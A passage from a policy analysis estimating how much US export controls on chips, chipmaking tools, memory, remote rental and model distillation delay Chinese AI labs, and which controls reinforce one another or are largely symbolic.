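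McGuire calls controls on tools the United States' "single most decisive leverage point." He argues that Washington can withhold AI chips only while China can't make them, so a failure on tools would eventually make the chip controls pointless. He estimates that a fab using only Chinese machines could produce 2004-level chips, and cites a forecast by ASML's chief executive that China needs 10 to 15 years to match ASML's best machines.

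This fits the direction of the results, in which tool controls go from causing no delay to causing the longest one within five years. If ASML's chief executive is right, the effect would keep growing after 2031. But ASML sells to China and has a reason to play down how soon Chinese rivals could replace it. A control that delays a rival by less than a month over three years also isn't "decisive". McGuire's case is strongest if the contest lasts well into the 2030s.

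Patel and colleagues also prefer the tool controls in the MATCH Act to a ban on remote use, but their reasons mainly concern the harm each would do to the United States and don't show that tool controls would cause a longer delay. They point out that Nvidia and AMD employ engineers in China who write some of the basic software for their chips, and that American start-ups build on research that Chinese labs publish.

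Some analysts think the controls have delayed China only slightly. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity*, published in July, predicts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers for ordinary memory in 2027, for processors in 2027 or 2028, and for the newest high-bandwidth memory in 2028. AI Central reports that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 while running pilot production of 5-nanometre chips. If these forecasts are right, Chinese output will more than double each year, and by 2031 cutting off foreign chips will set China back by a month or less.

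But China could break free of the controls and still be behind. Futurum itself treats memory as the limit on how many AI chips China can make and calls processors the hard case. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". Blablová and Rahman concluded in 2025 that Chinese developers would be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, and nothing in Epoch AI's newer estimates contradicts that conclusion.

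Chinese executives mostly agree about chips, as the remarks by Liang Wenfeng, Justin Lin and Tang Jie suggest. Anthropic's paper quotes another executive, at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and didn't think importing them would slow China's own industry. The paper also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said labs distill to avoid building their own data pipelines. Anthropic chose these quotations to support its case, but a Chinese cloud company that wants to buy American chips has little to gain from telling Washington how much they would help.

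### When AI does the research

These estimates all assume that people set the pace of research. If AI systems do more of the work, chips also determine how many researchers a country has. A country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, each writing code or checking experiments. Epoch AI warns that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

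For example, suppose AI doubles the pace of progress in the United States but speeds China up only 1.5-fold, because China runs fewer agents. The Chinese lag then grows by three months every year, and China would need four months at its own pace to match the extra progress the United States makes each year. Even fairly weak returns to adding agents could cause this. If the pace of research rose with the eighth root of the number of agents, ten times as many agents would make research only 1.33 times as fast, and a tenfold gap in chips would produce these figures.

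This would add six months to the lag by the end of 2028. Combined with the central effects of the three denials, it would put China very roughly a year or more behind, which is within Anthropic's range but well short of 24 months.

There is some evidence that AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the estimated speedup ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of it. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most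 informative.

OpenAI's figures are more mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as measures such as the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. A second post with the same title (November 2026) estimated that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to customers.

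The November post also shows why chips matter here. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, 500 researchers would use about $440 million worth a year, and a company short of chips would have to take the computing capacity for that from its customers or training runs.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Google DeepMind. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed one model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major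 factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The lab may have sped up in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have been less cautious in an interview than the lab was in reporting its measurements.

The measured lag is also evidence against a growing gap, at least so far. If American progress had doubled in speed in late 2025 while Chinese progress didn't change, the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found for the period since 2023 would have grown to nine and a half months within a year. Instead, American and Chinese public models in late 2026 are about three to six months apart. Either the speed-up is smaller than METR thinks, or Chinese labs have sped up too, or American companies haven't released their biggest gains.

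Chinese labs may have sped up partly by using American agents. Anthropic says these labs use American models as research tools as well as for distillation. An agent reached through a reseller runs on American chips, so chip controls can't stop a lab from using it for research. Closing reseller accounts would slow the lab's research as well as cut off training data, and could matter more each year. Nobody has published an estimate of how much Chinese research depends on American agents.

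AI-driven research would also move a foreign chip cutoff above a tool ban at five years, because it adds more delay when a shortage starts earlier. Under the same eighth-root rule, the shortage from a chip cutoff would slow Chinese research a little from the start and add another 2.6 months by 2031, for a total of 4.4 months. The shortage from a tool ban would come later and add only 1.3 months, for a total of 3.8.

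Timing matters even more if the speed-up comes soon. Rhodium Group describes the dispute over export controls as largely about whether it will. Anthropic and others who want strict controls think the United States has a limited time, possibly months, to use its lead in chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others who want looser controls expect AI-driven research to be part of ordinary progress. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By then, a tool ban imposed today would have delayed Chinese labs hardly at all, while losing foreign chips or American models would have delayed them by a month or more.

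## Which controls reinforce one another, and which are largely symbolic?

How much a control achieves depends heavily on which other controls are in force. By the end of 2031, a complete ban on chipmaking tools would have delayed Chinese labs by less than a month if they could freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but by about four months if they could get no foreign chips. Some other rules would do almost nothing in either case.

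A control is symbolic if removing it would barely change the rival's lag. This can happen when the rival has a cheap substitute, enforcement is weak, or the rival has already stopped buying the restricted product. The test works for individual rules but not for whole categories, since "chip controls" include both powerful rules and symbolic ones.

### Rules that change little

The short-lived licence requirement for closed model weights was symbolic. American developers already kept their best weights private, and officials never enforced the rule. Its repeal in November gave no developer a reason to start selling weights to China.

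The American cap on H200 sales is symbolic for now because China is buying far fewer chips than it allows. The cap would allow about 850,000 chips, and Grunewald estimates that 40,000 have reached the mainland. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing to approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The chips in Hong Kong have about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year.

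Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The 25 percent US tariff on these chips doesn't stop determined buyers from getting them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $110,000 a chip, so a 25 percent tariff on the much lower official price would hardly matter.

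The test can mislead when two limits cover the same thing. Washington could lift its cap on the H200 with no effect because Beijing restricts imports, and if Washington banned the chip, Beijing could lift its own restrictions with little effect. Removing both limits would matter, even though each looks symbolic while the other is in place. The chips in Hong Kong alone would move Chinese labs forward by about three weeks. The American cap is therefore a backstop in case Beijing eases its restrictions.

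Nvidia's own rule for cloud companies adds very little. In early November, Nvidia told foreign providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A provider could comply while earning 49 percent of its revenue from Chinese tenants. The government's stricter rule on remote use followed less than two weeks later.

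Other rules are weak because the rival has a substitute. CXMT can bond memory on older machines instead of Hanmi's. It can also etch holes with Tokyo Electron's tools instead of Lam Research's, unless Japan joins the American ban.

A limit on the performance of exported chips can have a real effect even when companies openly work around it. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If we assume that each card does as much arithmetic as an H20, the order equals about 450,000 H100s. The same money would buy 875,000 of Nvidia's B300s at $40,000 each, equal to almost 3 million H100s. The limit would therefore still cut the computing power these companies can buy with that money by about 85 percent.

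### Closing one route and leaving the other open

If Washington bans chip sales but allows rental, the chips go to Malaysia instead of China, and Chinese labs use them remotely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years". Banning rental without stopping smuggling has the same weakness, because some renters will buy smuggled chips instead.

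ChinaTalk's figures show that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 1 million were rented and 450,000 smuggled. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year and companies could replace half of the chips lost from one route through the other, ending rental alone would delay Chinese labs by about one month, and ending smuggling alone by less than half a month. Ending both would delay them by 3.5 months, more than twice the sum of the separate delays.

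Even if nobody switched routes, the two controls together would cause a longer delay than the sum of their separate delays, though only by about half a month. This is because the second control would remove the same number of chips from a smaller stock, and so a larger share of it.

### Chips and the machines that make them

A ban on chipmaking tools leaves China short of chips, but selling it strong foreign chips makes up the shortage. Refusing it finished chips while selling it tools delays China only until its own fabs can make enough. The table gives the delay by the end of 2031, using the previous section's central projection. A lifted control means open sales, and a complete one means no sales, smuggling, rental or servicing.

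| Control made complete | Delay if the other control is lifted | Delay if the other stays as it is | Delay if the other is also complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and servicing | 0.8 months | 2.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Foreign chips | 0.7 months | 1.8 months | 3.4 months |

Complete bans on both chips and chipmaking tools would together delay Chinese labs by 5.9 months, compared with 4.3 months if their separate effects were added up. Each ban adds about five times as much delay when the other is complete as when the other is lifted. Washington would therefore lose most of the delay from a tool ban if it later allowed sales of Blackwell chips to China.

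Combining chip and tool controls matters much less in the short run. After one year, cutting off foreign chips would delay Chinese labs by about 1.5 months whether or not China could buy tools, because the new tools wouldn't be producing chips yet.

### Memory and logic

Controls on memory and on logic dies partly duplicate each other, because an AI chip needs both. On Patel and colleagues' figures, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has cut Huawei's output this year from a possible 4 million H100-equivalents to about 880,000. Halving Huawei's supply of logic dies instead would have cut output to 2 million. Halving it on top of the memory shortage would not reduce output further, because Huawei would still have more logic dies than it had memory for.

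Controls on memory and logic chips therefore have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects while one type of chip is much scarcer than the other. Controls on tools for making logic chips are still a useful backstop, since Epoch AI expects the weakness of Huawei's chips to matter more as Chinese memory production grows. But allowing HBM sales again would undo a lot of the delay at once, even with every tool control in place.

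The controls on memory reinforce each other. A ban on Korean HBM gives CXMT more customers, and a ban on the tools for making HBM limits how many of them it can supply. With only one of the bans, Huawei could get its memory from whichever source was left unrestricted.

### Distillation and computing power

In the formula for effective compute, the delays from blocking distillation and limiting chips add up. A twofold loss from one and a 1.36-fold loss from the other multiply to a 2.72-fold loss, which is a delay of 4.8 months.

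In practice, the two controls together probably delay a lab by somewhat more than the sum of their separate delays, because a lab that can't buy chips has more money to spend on American models. Suppose a chip shortage led a lab to collect more answers from those models, so that distillation made its chips 2.4 times as productive instead of twice as productive (both figures are invented). The chip limit alone would then delay the lab by 0.6 months instead of 1.5. If American developers also blocked distillation, the lab couldn't compensate this way, and the combined delay would be the full 4.8 months. If only distillation were limited, the lab could compensate by using more chips to train for longer or to run more experiments to find the methods for itself.

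A lab needs chips to improve a distilled model with reinforcement learning, so a severe chip shortage makes each answer it collects from another lab's model less useful, and blocking distillation less important. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than the opposite one, where a shortage makes blocking distillation more important.

The defences against distillation also depend on one another. Account bans don't stop labs from buying other people's conversations with a model (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Hiding the model's reasoning does help, because the transcripts that honest customers sell won't contain it either.

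### Do sales keep China dependent on Nvidia?

Nvidia and some American officials argue that refusing to sell chips to China is self-defeating. Jensen Huang, who is back in charge of Nvidia according to Nanos and colleagues, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, selling chips keeps Chinese labs writing code for Nvidia's CUDA software, which makes switching harder every year, and deprives Huawei of sales that would pay for better chips.

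This argument is strongest on software. Epoch AI explains that leading AI developers push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose faults, which Nvidia fixes in its software and accounts for in its next designs. Export controls give Huawei similarly demanding customers, who may be even more helpful because many Chinese labs publish their methods and want Chinese chips to succeed. Better software could gain a lab using only Huawei's chips three months, which would cancel much of what a chip ban achieves.

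So far this has happened only on a small scale, according to Epoch AI. Huawei can learn from customers even if Nvidia stays in China, because Chinese companies already run inference on Huawei's chips. Nvidia sales would slow that learning mainly in model training, where Huawei's software is weakest.

The claim that sales would weaken Huawei is much less convincing, because Huawei can't make enough chips for the customers it already has. If Alibaba buys an H200 instead of Ascends, another company will buy the Ascends. An Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, so China would end up with less computing power only if each H200 sold stopped Huawei from making more than two Ascends. As long as memory limits Huawei's output, an H200 sale would barely reduce the number of Ascends it makes.

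That could change if Chinese memory production grew so quickly that Huawei had unsold chips. Nvidia's sales would then take customers from Huawei and leave it with less money to expand, though Beijing would probably replace much of that money.

Beijing also limits how much Chinese companies can depend on Nvidia. In July, The Information reported that officials would let companies buy H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000, but wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The policy gives Chinese labs some Nvidia chips and reserves much of the market for Huawei.

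Selling weaker chips is easier to defend. The RTX Pro 5500 order would keep developers at three of China's biggest technology companies on CUDA. If the estimate of 450,000 H100-equivalents is right, it would also move Chinese labs forward by about two weeks. That may be worth accepting to slow the progress of Huawei's software, but only if Beijing, which banned the similar RTX 6000D, lets the cards in.

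### Costs that can cancel the delay

A control loses its value if it slows American labs as much as Chinese ones. Lost sales alone are unlikely to slow American labs that much, because the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China was about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

Toolmakers would lose more. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act's proposed limits would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Allied toolmakers can earn up to a quarter of their income from servicing machines in China, according to ChinaTalk. Such losses would hurt shareholders, but they would slow American AI only if ASML cut back on developing the machines that TSMC needs, which seems unlikely while demand for AI chips is so high.

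Allied resistance is a bigger risk, because the Netherlands enforces the most important tool control, the refusal to sell EUV machines. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should settle export controls by consultation. Dutch MPs have backed their government's opposition to the bill, and some want European measures to protect companies like ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

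By the previous section's central estimates, a complete ban on tools would delay China by 2.5 months by 2031, while losing the existing tool controls would speed it up by 4.2 months. Pressing the allies for a complete ban would therefore be worth the risk unless it had more than about a 37 percent chance of destroying the existing controls. The actual risk seems far lower. The Dutch government objects to Washington making its decisions for it, but that doesn't mean it wants to sell China EUV machines. ChinaTalk points out that the allies have put up with worse, including American threats to annex Greenland and to leave NATO.

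China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. In September, Washington and Beijing extended their trade truce by only two months, and American officials said China's rare-earth deliveries were already falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

Retaliation is a particular problem for tool controls because China could act within weeks, while by the end of 2029 a tool ban would have delayed Chinese labs by less than a month. If a rare-earth embargo set American data centres back by one month in 2027, the United States would be worse off for about three years. A chip cutoff or a block on distillation would at least delay Chinese labs in the same year as the retaliation.

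ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing may react less strongly if Congress imposes the tool controls, because the president can say he has no choice. Its main precedent is the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms while the White House was trying to improve relations. This precedent is less reassuring than ChinaTalk makes it sound, because Moscow responded by refusing to bring a trade agreement with Washington into force. The White House is already trying this approach with Europe, where it has described the MATCH Act as Congress's initiative, according to 葉.

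Beijing has made threats over other controls too. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rule on remote use, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi met on friendly terms in Shenzhen but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The threat may have been partly a bargaining position.

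In September, China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models over distillation. China has less to withhold in AI models. It could stop its labs from publishing their weights, which many American companies use, but those companies would keep the copies they have. The danger is that it would restrict rare earth exports instead. Putting distillers on the Entity List therefore looks like a poor choice, since it would do little to stop distillation and would give Beijing an official act to retaliate against. Better defences at OpenAI and Anthropic would do more to stop distillation and would provoke Beijing less.

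### How the rules compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far. "Effect" means the delay a rule causes by about 2031, or sooner for rules that work quickly.

| Rule | Effect | Speed | Leakage | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' account bans and distillation defences | Moderate | Months | High, through resellers and bought transcripts | All leading developers taking part |
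| Licences for closed weights (repealed) | Symbolic | None | Never tested | Developers' own secrecy |
| Near-ban on Blackwell chips | Large | Months | High, through smuggling | The rule on remote use, then tool controls |
| Cap and tariff on the H200 | Symbolic for now | Months, if Beijing allows imports | Some, through intermediaries | Beijing's import policy |
| Licences for remote use | Moderate | Months | Not yet known; omits data centres in the United States | Action against smuggling |
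| Nvidia's 51 percent rule | Symbolic | None | High | The government's rule on remote use |
| Ban on HBM sales | Large until Chinese HBM improves | About two years, because of the stockpile | Some smuggling | Controls on tools for making HBM |
| Refusal to sell EUV machines | Large and growing | Years | None known | Dutch cooperation and limits on chip sales |
| American ban on etching and deposition tools | Small by itself | Years | High, through Japanese and Chinese machines | Matching Japanese rules |
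| Ban on Hanmi's bonders | Symbolic | None | High, through older machines | Controls on other HBM tools |
| Ban on allied servicing (proposed) | Small at first, possibly large by 2031 | Years | Moderate, through local engineers and copied parts | Allied cooperation and controls on parts |
| Entity List for distillers (proposed) | Small | Months | High | The lab's need for American suppliers |
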